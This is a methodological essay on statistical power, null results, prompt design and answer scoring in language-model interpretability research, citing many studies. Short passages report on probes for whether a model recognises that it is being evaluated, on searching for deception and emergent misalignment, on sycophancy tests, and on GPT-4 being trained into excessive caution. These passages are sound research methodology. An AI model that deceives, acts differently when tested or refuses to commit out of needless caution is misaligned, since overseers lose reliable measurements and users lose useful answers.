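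An earlier version of Braun's test shows why a low false positive rate is not enough to validate an instrument. On the more realistic activations, it never gave a false positive, but it also lost all its power to detect a planted effect. It assumed that superficial differences between the two sets of questions were equally easy to decode at every layer, whereas in these data they became harder to decode in later layers. The corrected test estimates this pattern from a superficial feature of the text that the analyst chooses. It detected the planted effect 82.5% of the time when that feature closely tracked the real difference between the sets, but only 45% of the time when it tracked the difference loosely. The false positive rate was no more than 5% in either case, so an analyst who chose a poor feature would get more null results with no other warning.

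Synthetic data can make an instrument look better than it is. When Braun moved to real models, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution used to judge the result, which the main simulations had not shown. Allowing for this extra variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. This is a good reason to plant effects in real activations, as in the procedure above. But even that tests only the later steps of the measurement, because the researcher adds the vector after the model has read the prompt. To test whether the prompt and dataset bring out a mechanism, a researcher needs a known circuit, such as the one in GPT-2 small.

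Planted effects can also support a surprising null result. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it misbehave much more widely. One explanation predicts a flat direction, along which the model can change with very little effect on its loss. Nadaf measured how fast the loss grows along various directions. The loss normally grows as the square of the distance, but along a flat direction it grows as a higher power. The measured exponents were all about 2.00, so there was no sign of a flat direction.

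In the appendix on instrument checks, Nadaf explains why this was not just a failure of the method. Nadaf planted a direction along which the loss grew as the fourth power by construction, and decided beforehand that the method had to return an exponent above 3. It returned 4.00, and it returned 2.00 for a planted ordinary direction. This is good evidence that the method would have detected a direction as flat as the planted one, but weaker evidence about slight departures from 2, since Nadaf planted only one degree of flatness. Because the growth of the loss was artificial, the check mainly tests the curve fitting.

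Before running the model, Nadaf also simulated the main statistics, both with no effect and with a planted one. Nadaf used the simulations to check whether each statistic varied from sample to sample, gave false positives no more often than intended, detected the planted effect, and grew as that effect grew. Three of the six simulations led Nadaf to change the design. One showed that a ratio gives erratic values when its denominator could be zero, so Nadaf reported ratios only when the confidence interval for the denominator excluded zero.

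### Calculating the minimum detectable effect

If the score is an average over items, a formula gives a quick estimate:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation / √*n*,

where the standard deviation is that of the effect across items and *n* is the number of independent items. The standard deviation divided by √*n* is the standard error of the average. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation would push the average below the threshold half the time. For the average to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which makes 2.8 in total. For 90% power the factor is about 3.24.

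With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 23 items, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.3 / √23 = 0.175. An experiment of this size would usually miss an effect of 0.08. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take (2.8 × 0.3 / 0.08)² = 110.25 items, which rounds up to 111.

These numbers are close to those from Reblitz-Richardson's erratic readings in Llama, where the standard deviation was 0.31 and the effect seen in the other model was 0.083. The scatter in Llama came from an outcome at its ceiling, and a calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of items would settle the comparison of interest, a ratio whose confidence interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. The calculation took an afternoon and avoided a pointless run. In general, a researcher can use the standard deviation from a small pilot to judge whether the full experiment is worth running.

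The items must be independent. Ten completions of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 23 prompts with ten completions each do not provide 230 independent items. Nadaf therefore treats each distinct prompt as a single unit.

The formula also works for paired success-or-failure outcomes. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested whether warnings help AI agents recover when a software tool returns a faulty result. For one kind of fault, the agent completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without warnings. The totals matched because nine tasks changed from failure to success and nine from success to failure. Scoring each task as +1, −1 or 0 gives a standard deviation of 0.6, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.6 / √50 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. Panthi and Abdelfattah report about 23 and say that their null result is consistent with any smaller effect.

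### A passed control with too little power

In their main analysis of individual listeners, Zhang and Yao tested whether each person's EEG tracked that person's own ratings of the music. As a positive control, they used the EEG to predict how far into the session each trial came. This should always be possible, because the electrodes and the listener's alertness drift over time. The control passed for 29 of 31 listeners, but the main analysis gave only 9 significant results in 248 tests, fewer than the 12.4 expected by chance. Removing interference from eye movements had raised the number of listeners passing the control from 26 to 29, while the number of significant results in the main analysis fell from 13 to 9.

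Zhang and Yao concluded that their null result was uninformative about correlations below roughly 0.5, because each listener had rated only about 30 pieces of music. When they planted correlations of known strength in simulated data with the same covariance as the recordings, the analysis detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10–13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 314 trials per person, and detecting a correlation of 0.20 as often would take 1,364. The control had passed because drift over a session is a much stronger effect.

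A standard formula for a simple correlation would have given 47 trials as enough to detect a correlation of 0.40. That estimate was too low, probably because the analysis also had to learn which combination of many EEG measures mattered, using the same few trials. A probe has the same problem because it has to find a direction among hundreds or thousands of dimensions before it can predict anything. Planting effects and running the full analysis is therefore safer for probes than relying on a formula.

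Zhang and Yao confirmed the problem using a real effect, the brain's response to a tone, in recordings of 75 other people. The response was obvious in the group average. With 240 trials per person, they detected it in 72 of the 75 (96%), but with 30 trials the detection rate was 53%.

### Zero hits in *n* trials

When an intervention fails in every trial, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula above wrongly gives a minimum detectable effect of zero. Reblitz-Richardson had a similar problem when an intervention changed the model's response in 0 of 7 cases. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave an interval of zero width because every resample of seven failures contains only failures.

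When an intervention fails in every trial, the rule of three gives an approximate upper 95% limit on its true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the probability of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 0 successes in 7 trials the limit is 0.43, so the intervention might still work in about two cases out of five. The exact limit is 0.35; the approximation overstates it for very small samples. With no successes in 100 trials the limit is 3%, and excluding a rate above 1% takes about 300 such trials.

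The rule assumes that the instrument would have recorded every success. If it detects only a fraction *q* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*qn*). A developer who finds no sign of deception in 300 conversations, using a probe that detects half of all cases, can rule out a rate above 2%, not 1%. If nobody has measured *q* for that kind of deception, the search gives no limit.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were zero. Failing to reject zero is not evidence for zero, because a small, noisy experiment will usually fail to reject it whether or not there is a real effect. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. At the 5% level, the researcher can reject that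 hypothesis if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

Panthi and Abdelfattah estimated an effect of zero in two experiments, but with different precision. In the experiment with 50 tasks, the 90% interval runs to about 14 percentage points on either side. The other experiment tested the same monitoring system without any faults. The agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitoring, and the 90% interval extends only about 4.5 points each way. If someone had decided in advance that 5 points was the smallest difference that mattered, only the second experiment would have established equivalence. Panthi and Abdelfattah describe some of their other null results as "bounding rather than establishing equivalence".

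Showing equivalence can take more data than people expect. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 23 items, the 90% interval extends about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, so the experiment could not establish equivalence within a margin of 0.08 even if the estimate were zero. Doing so with 80% power would take about 121 items if the true effect is zero. The researcher also has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any null result passes if the margin is wide enough.

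### Wording a null

"The model does not represent X" claims far more than any single null result can support. A good report says what the researcher tried, where they tried it, and how large an effect the result excludes. For the experiment with 23 items, it might read:

> Patching head 9.3 at the final token of 23 sentences changed the normalised logit difference by 0.02 on average (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). The same procedure detected head 9.9, a known name mover. With 23 sentences, the procedure had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.175.

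The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect the experiment was likely to detect, while the confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible given the results. If the average had been 0.10, the interval would have run from −0.02 to 0.22. The result would still have been null, but an effect of 0.20 would have remained plausible, even though it is larger than the minimum detectable effect.

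Reblitz-Richardson similarly recommends including the detection limit in the claim. Instead of claiming a "dissociation" between two directions in OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson suggests writing that no coupling was detectable above a cosine of 0.10, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random directions. This is an improvement, but 0.10 is the cosine that was measured, not the weakest coupling the method could reliably detect. Researchers could find that limit by planting couplings of known strength.

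If the positive control failed, or the power was very low, researchers should report the measurement as uninformative and make no claim about the mechanism. Zhang and Yao, for example, withdrew their analysis of a separate set of skin-conductance recordings from 94 people instead of reporting a null result, because none of the participants passed both controls.

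## Checking the prompt

Planted effects can't test the prompt, so it needs separate checks. A prompt can hide a mechanism by failing to engage it, by letting the model reach the answer by a simpler route, or by triggering a trained habit of answering that overrides it. Each row below pairs a prompt that can hide a mechanism with one that may reveal it.

| Problem | Prompt that can hide the mechanism | Prompt that may reveal it |
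|---|---|---|
| Never calls on it | "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" | The same kind of question about the tenth pair in a list of twenty |
| Cheaper route | "Astrid Lindgren was born in" (Sweden) | "Bruce Willis was born in" (Germany) |
| Trained habit | "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" | "Is it more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know the curtains were new?" |

### Prompts that never call on the mechanism

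Studies of lists with two or three pairs found that models answer questions like "Who loves pie?" by position. The model locates the clause that contains "pie", then retrieves the name from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of twenty pairs and found two further mechanisms. A lexical mechanism retrieves the name paired with the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to the answer.

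They told these apart with activation patching. In a short version of their design, the original prompt has Ann loving ale, Joe loving jam, Pete loving pie and Tim loving tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copy the activation at the last token of the other prompt into the original run. If the activation carries the position "second clause", the model answers "jam". If it carries the word "Ann", the answer is "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer is "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

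With twenty pairs or groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers at the two ends but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a list of two, both pairs are at the ends, so a search for the lexical mechanism there could easily have found nothing.

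### Prompts that allow a cheaper route

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" by recalling her birthplace or by guessing Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) separated these cases. For guesses based on cues, they used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorized any facts. For recall, they used well-known facts that the model consistently got right and that their filters for such cues did not flag.

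They then corrupted the subject's name and restored one activation at a time, a form of activation patching called causal tracing. On 1,000 recall prompts in GPT-2 XL, influence peaked clearly in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name, which matched earlier claims that these MLPs store facts. On 1,000 prompts that the model answered from cues, no position stood out. A researcher who used only the second kind of prompt would have missed the model's memory mechanism.

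A mixed dataset can hide the problem. When Saynova and colleagues combined prompts answered by recall, cues and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the peak reappeared, although two thirds of the prompts were not examples of recall. They also judged that 510 of the 1,209 prompts behind the original claim about fact storage probably relied on cues.

### Prompts that trigger a habit

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave GPT-4 stories in which someone causes offence without meaning to. In one, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. But it answered correctly for every story when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

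A model that always answered "didn't know" would also have scored perfectly, so the researchers wrote new versions of the stories. Some implied that the speaker did know, and others gave no hint. GPT-4's answers changed accordingly. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original question, but it did not distinguish between the two new kinds of story. Its high score probably came partly from a bias towards "didn't know".

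Strachan and colleagues suggest that training against unsupported claims made GPT-4 too cautious to commit to an answer. GPT-4's answers fit this explanation, but the researchers had no access to its activations and couldn't check it there. If they are right, an intervention scored by the model's reply to the original question could have missed the inference, while a probe on earlier activations might have found it. Similar caution could affect whether a model reports a concept that researchers have injected into its activations.

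### The case of nested grammar

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) compared the probabilities that four GPT-2 models gave to the right and wrong verb forms. Without "near the cabinets", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds"). With it, they fell below chance on that verb when the inner noun was singular and the nouns around it were plural, as they are here. People had stayed above chance in an earlier experiment with similar Italian sentences. The paper concluded that the models had a shortcoming in recursive processing.

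However, the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, whereas the models saw only the test sentence. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger model, several example sentences before each test. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of this research, Chinchilla then did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that, even after training, people seemed to be near chance on the first few difficult sentences they saw.

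Chinchilla's size may have helped, but the larger GPT-3 had failed in the same hard condition without examples. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, treat the case as a warning about auxiliary task demands, meaning anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Here, the models had to work out from a single sentence what the people had been told and shown.

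In a later paper, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Half the sentences described plausible events, and the other half had the same grammar but implausible content, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Three models answering without extended reasoning scored about 80% at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. They scored about equally well on both kinds of sentence at one and two levels, but at six they scored over nine percentage points higher on the plausible ones.

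The models are from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. Lampinen's result shows that the earlier failures did not prove that models can't handle nesting. The newer result shows that a model can get some nested sentences right by relying on what usually happens in the world. Someone looking for the mechanism that tracks nesting should therefore give the model examples and test it on implausible sentences.

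### How much results vary with the prompt

Several groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that reflects whether the model classifies a prompt as an evaluation. They average the activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use, and score how well the resulting direction separates new cases. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much this score depends on the wording of the prompts. Noël paired each of six test announcements with each of six phrasings that suggest ordinary use, keeping the task text identical within each of the 36 pairs.

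Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Three pairs that announced the test in the same words gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82, so a researcher who used only the second pair would have reported no relationship. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

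More test items would not have helped much. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison between models as

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *P*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/*kn*),

where *M* is the variance between models, *P* is the variance that arises because different prompts favour different models, *I* is the same for test items, *R* is the remainder, *k* is the number of prompt pairs and *n* the number of item samples. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because *P* stays as large as before. Unlimited prompts, with the items as they were, would raise it to 0.541.

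Noël calculates that about nine prompt pairs would give a conventional reliability of 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores imply. With the smaller differences Noël measured, no number of prompts would be enough. These estimates rest on four models and prompts written for the purpose. Two other model families showed the same general pattern but quite different reliabilities, so nine is a rough guide at best.

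The circuits that researchers extract also vary with the prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the indirect object task in GPT-2 small one sentence at a time. The circuits formed clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and heads received different signals in different clusters. An experimenter who ablates a signal found with "John and Mary" may therefore see little effect with "Mary and John".

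Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the sentence or changing active to passive. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested whether it worked on another variant. In 136 comparisons between two variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For indirect object identification, both transferred in just 3 of 21 comparisons.

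Some of this variation may be noise in the extraction method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions for a rating task changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did. A panel of prompts therefore needs a baseline for how much the result varies when the prompt stays the same.

A small 2026 project on alignment evaluations used such a baseline, comparing the score changes from rewording prompts with those from repeating the original prompts. It reworded seven prompts in 26 ways and ran them on 14 models. In a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repetition did. In tests of honesty and persuasion, the difference was less clear. Presenting the question as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, but most other rewordings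 had no consistent effect across models.

### A procedure for checking prompts

Before looking for a mechanism, a researcher should confirm that the model shows the behaviour with the exact prompt and formatting they will use. Rai and colleagues study each model only on tasks it performs with reasonable accuracy, because a circuit cannot explain behaviour the model doesn't show. If the model fails, the researcher should try adding examples or asking which answer is more likely before concluding that it lacks the ability.

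The next step is to write a panel of prompts that differ in wording, examples, chat format and background information. For the sentence about John and Mary, it could look like this:

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "When John and Mary went to the office" | "When Mary and John went to the office" |
| Examples | None | Two completed sentences with other names |
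| Chat format | Plain text to continue | A user's request to complete the sentence |
| Background information | None | An opening sentence about the office that names nobody |

Crossing these features gives 16 prompts, which lets you detect features that only have an effect together. Each prompt should use the same set of names and objects. Suppose a smaller panel crosses wording, examples and chat format, and the eight prompts give patching effects of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.31 and 0.28. The mean is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.05, which is a null result. But if the two large effects come from the two prompts that have both examples and the chat format, there is probably a mechanism that is obscured by averaging.

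A report should therefore give the result for every prompt and the spread as well as the mean. The pattern in the last two prompts is still only a lead, because trying many prompts makes a false positive more likely. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes exploratory prompting, which looks for new behaviour, from prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to test a hypothesis. A prompting study of this pattern would need new prompts with both features.

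The last check is whether the prompt's wording reveals the answer. Noël trained a classifier only on which words each prompt contained. It separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With shuffled labels it scored 0.515. A model or probe could therefore succeed on this dataset without representing evaluation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly reports that such probes respond mostly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts.

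A researcher can run the same word-count test in minutes. They can also remove the information the mechanism needs and see whether the model's answer stays the same. For example, they can replace a real person with an invented one whose name suggests the same country. The examples in the prompt need checking too, because if the right answer is always the first name in them, the model can copy that pattern instead of working out who received the book.

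### Mechanisms that need a special prompt

One objection to this procedure is that a mechanism found only under a special prompt is not the one the model ordinarily uses. If a model tracks nested grammar only when the prompt includes several examples, perhaps it does something else in normal use.

Whether a mechanism exists and how often it operates are separate questions. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so anything the model does under an unusual prompt is something it could already do given that input. A researcher needs a random sample of ordinary inputs to find out how often it does so. A mechanism for deception that operates in one conversation in 10,000 is not typical of the model, but it would still operate about 100 times in a million conversations.

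*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word of a couplet's second line from activations at the end of the first line. The results suggest that models build a representation useful for planning when a couplet calls for one. Ordinary text rarely contains couplets, so a search through random web pages would probably find almost no sign of this representation. We could learn from that null result how often models plan rhymes, but not whether they can.

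The objection is stronger when the prompt might teach the model the method as well as trigger its use. For example, the model could copy a pattern from several solved nested sentences. Researchers can test this with examples that show the format of the task but contain no nesting. If the mechanism still appears on nested test sentences, the model did not get it from the examples.

A suitable prompt can also produce a null result that is probably correct. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on a couplet prompt for which earlier work had found planning in another model. Gemma completed the rhyme but showed no sign of having chosen the rhyming word in advance. Suppressing the features for that word had changed the words leading up to it in the other model, but did not in Gemma. *Where's the Plan?* found that the planning signal grows with model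 size in the Gemma-3 family, which makes it more plausible that this small model was improvising.

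## Checking how the model's answer is scored

GPT-2 small computes about 50,000 logits for each token it predicts. Researchers reduce these to a single score before measuring the effect of an intervention, and the same intervention can have a large effect on one score and none on another. Six scores are common for the sentence about John and Mary.

| Score | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
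| Sampled text | Whether the model writes "Mary" | Changes too small to alter the text |
| Probability of one token | P("Mary") | Changes when the probability is already near 0 or 1 |
| Logit difference | "Mary" minus "John" | Components that raise or lower both names equally |
| Sum over spellings | P("Mary") + P("mary") + P("MARY") | Right answers in other words, such as "her" |
| Letter in a multiple-choice template | P("A"), where option A is Mary | Knowledge that the model fails to connect to the letter |
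| Probability of a whole answer | P("Mary and her sister") | A change in one token, if the score averages over all of them |

### Probability and logit difference

Softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, squeezes large logit differences into a narrow range near 0 or 1. When only two answers compete and the right one leads by *d* logits, its probability is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

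Suppose that ablating a head always lowers the logit difference by 2. The effect on the other scores depends on where the model started.

| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Top-scoring name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 0.998 → 0.982 | −0.016 | −0.02 | "Mary" both times |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | −0.46 | −1.00 | Changes to "John" |
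| 0 → −2 | 0.500 → 0.119 | −0.38 | −1.43 | From a tie to "John" |
| −4 → −6 | 0.018 → 0.002 | −0.016 | −1.98 | "John" both times |

The head shifts the logit difference by the same amount in every row, but its effect on the probability is about 25 times as large when the difference starts at 0 as when it starts at 6. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. Because the residual stream is a sum, the amount each component shifts the logit difference doesn't depend on what the others have added, apart from some rescaling. Log probability registers changes when the probability is near 0, but it barely moves once the right answer is well ahead.

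The logit difference can also miss real mechanisms. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between "Mary" and "John". Excluding such heads is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names, but a null result on this score is no evidence against a head that makes the model expect a name.

When a question has more than two options, the researcher also has to decide what to compare the right answer with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right answer's logit with the mean change across all four options. Some components help by lowering the wrong options' logits, and the right answer's logit alone would not show this.

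The logit difference can also produce false positives. A corrupted prompt makes the model strongly favour the wrong name. A patch that only damages the model and makes all its predictions more equal will therefore narrow the gap between the two names' logits and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately for this reason.

### A head that the probability score missed

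Zhang and Nanda also scored their 2023 patching experiment on GPT-2 small by probability. The result shows how a bounded score can hide a known component. They averaged the effects over 500 prompts and used the same threshold of two standard deviations. On the corrupted sentences, where "John" is the right answer, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03.

The negative name movers lower the probability of the right name, so patching one of them from the clean run should make "Mary" even less likely. But "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, and a probability can't fall below 0, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the detection threshold for negative effects, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. To be detected, a head had to remove at least nine tenths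 of the probability of "Mary". Head 11.10 removed almost three quarters, an effect of −0.022, and went undetected.

The same experiment detected head 11.10 when scored by the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda then tried a harsher corruption, replacing all the names with three unrelated ones. This left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005, and the probability score missed both negative name movers, which the logit difference still detected.

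The same problem occurs at the top of the scale, as it did for the Llama-3.1-8B outcome that had almost no room to rise. A researcher can check for both limits by comparing the largest possible rise and the largest possible fall with the detection threshold.

However, a better score doesn't fix other problems with the measurement. Zhang and Nanda missed the same two name movers whether they scored the answer by logit difference or by probability. Both appeared only when the researchers corrupted different words, which changed the contrast between the inputs.

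### Why greedy decoding gives exact zeros

In greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit at each step. If "Mary" leads by 3.5 logits, an ablation that reduces the lead by 3 doesn't change the text, but one that reduces it by 4 does. When several heads contribute to the lead, ablating any one of them may have no effect on the text. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that scores of this kind can also exaggerate the importance of one contributor among many, if it happens to push the model over the threshold.

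Sampling tokens according to their probabilities removes the sharp threshold but adds noise. Detecting a fall in probability from 0.998 to 0.982 with 80% power would take roughly 650 samples each with and without the intervention, whereas reading the logits directly takes one run in each condition.

Greedy decoding can hide a small effect, so exact zeros are not strong evidence of no effect. *What Would Falsify It?* tested whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a cue in the prompt, such as an expert's opinion. In Llama-3.2-3B, as in the smaller Qwen model, nearly all the effects on the text were exactly zero (1,987 of 2,010). The paper also measured the probabilities of the explanation's first token. Erasing the direction that encoded the cue shifted these probabilities 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself did (95% confidence interval 0.22% to 0.35%). This effect was small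 but clearly not zero. It was not specific to the cue, because a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it.

If every measured effect is exactly zero, the confidence interval for the average has zero width and would pass an equivalence test with any margin. That width reflects rounding rather than precision. The logits could have shifted without closing the gap between the top token and the next one, which might have been large. The zeros show that the text stayed the same on those prompts, but not that the model's internal computation was unaffected by the intervention, or that the text would stay the same on prompts where the top token has a smaller lead.

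To get a continuous score for a whole text, one can keep the text fixed and compare its log probability with and without the intervention. A small effect can then show up without crossing a threshold. Even so, low numerical precision can round small effects to zero. Between 16 and 32, the common number format bfloat16 has steps of 0.125, so a change of 0.05 in a logit can vanish. *What Would Falsify It?* used higher precision for all logit differences to avoid this.

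Scoring text also involves extracting the answer from it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this step separately by saving one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 maths problems and scoring them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37% accuracy, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and looking for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. Under the last rule, an intervention could turn a correct answer into a wrong one without changing the score, if the rule had already marked that answer wrong.

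### Several spellings of one answer

A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually treats "Yes", "yes" and the same words after a space as four different tokens. A researcher who scores only one of them may pick one the model never produces.

In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) examined a scoring rule for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The rule compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space. The model never produced either token in 9,000 questions, because it always answered with a capital letter and a leading space. On the hardest third of the questions, the rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This lowered the model's F1, an accuracy measure that combines false positives and misses, from 0.82 to 0.76.

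For someone testing an intervention, the loss of sensitivity would be worse than the loss of accuracy. If the intervention changed those 1,644 answers from "No" to "Yes", the rule would record no change in 56% of them, because it had already counted them as "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak also found that a rule can fail completely on another model. When they applied eight token numbers from LLaVA-1.5 to two models with different vocabularies, the rule gave the same answer to every question and F1 was 0.00, so every intervention would have produced a null result.

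The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of several spellings. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this for "HIGH" and "LOW", then takes

log P(all spellings of HIGH) − log P(all spellings of LOW).

When each side has only one spelling, this score is the ordinary logit difference. The two sets of spellings held at least 98% of the probability in every run, so the score left out very little. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) sets a minimum of 90% and excludes results below it from any analysis that needs the full distribution.

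Some spellings take more than one token. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses five spellings each of "true" and "false" but drops any that the tokenizer splits. This is simple, but it can leave one word with more spellings than the other. For numbers, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* multiplies the probabilities of successive digits, so the probability of "23" is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2". The paper counts a "2" as the number two only if the answer ends there, since otherwise the probability of "2" would include the probabilities of "20" and "23".

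A list of spellings still leaves out synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even when both are right, so a wrong option with only one common name can come out ahead. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen when the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. For example, if those options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and the strings outside the list share 0.15, the second option could reach only 0.45. The size of a measured effect may still be wrong even when the ranking is safe.

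### Letters and whole answers

Multiple-choice templates avoid the problem of synonyms because the answer is a single letter. But the model then has to work out the answer and also connect it to the right letter, a step called symbol binding. If it fails, either step may be at fault. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses the example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow as option A. Because this question contains its own answer, it tests symbol binding almost by itself, which makes it a good control for a null result on harder questions.

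*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) warns that the two steps can also mislead researchers who patch activations. Many experiments intervene only at the last token, just before the letter, so they may miss how the model chose an option if it did so at an earlier token.

The letter may also differ from the answer the model would write. Chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure" or "The answer is", so the probabilities of "A" to "D" as the first token can be small and misleading. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these probabilities are a very poor guide to the text answers of models trained to follow instructions. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst was tested on a four-option benchmark, where chance is 25%. It scored 30.2% when the researchers used first-token probabilities and 50.8% when they read its text. For Mistral-7B, the two scores were almost equal.

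The gap remains in newer models, and either method can give the higher score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the two methods on a cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by token probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. So neither method is a safe default. For models that reason before they answer, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities do not measure the final answer.

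An intervention that changes which option letter a model chooses may not have the same effect on its free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added vectors to models' activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, first in two-option questions and then in free text. For sycophancy, the free-text score was 1.35 with the weakening vector, 2.29 with no intervention and 2.77 with the strengthening vector, as expected. For hallucination, it was 1.86 with no intervention and about 2.08 with either the weakening or the strengthening vector. A researcher who scored only free text and compared the two hallucination vectors with each other would have found no difference, although both had raised the score.

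Scoring the probability of the whole answer removes the need for answer letters, but the score then depends on the answer's length. A longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities, so it is usually lower. Many researchers correct for this by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) does when comparing letters with whole answers on eight benchmarks. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found that this correction can be too strong. After early training, singular verbs that took two tokens always scored higher with the correction than plural verbs that took one.

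This can happen because the first part of a word often makes the rest nearly certain. Suppose a one-token verb has a probability of 0.10, and a two-token verb has 0.02 for its first token and 0.95 for its second. The two-token verb is about five times less likely, but it scores higher because its average log probability is −1.98, compared with −2.30 for the one-token verb. If the score gives the same answer in nearly every case, an intervention that affects the choice of verb may never change that answer.

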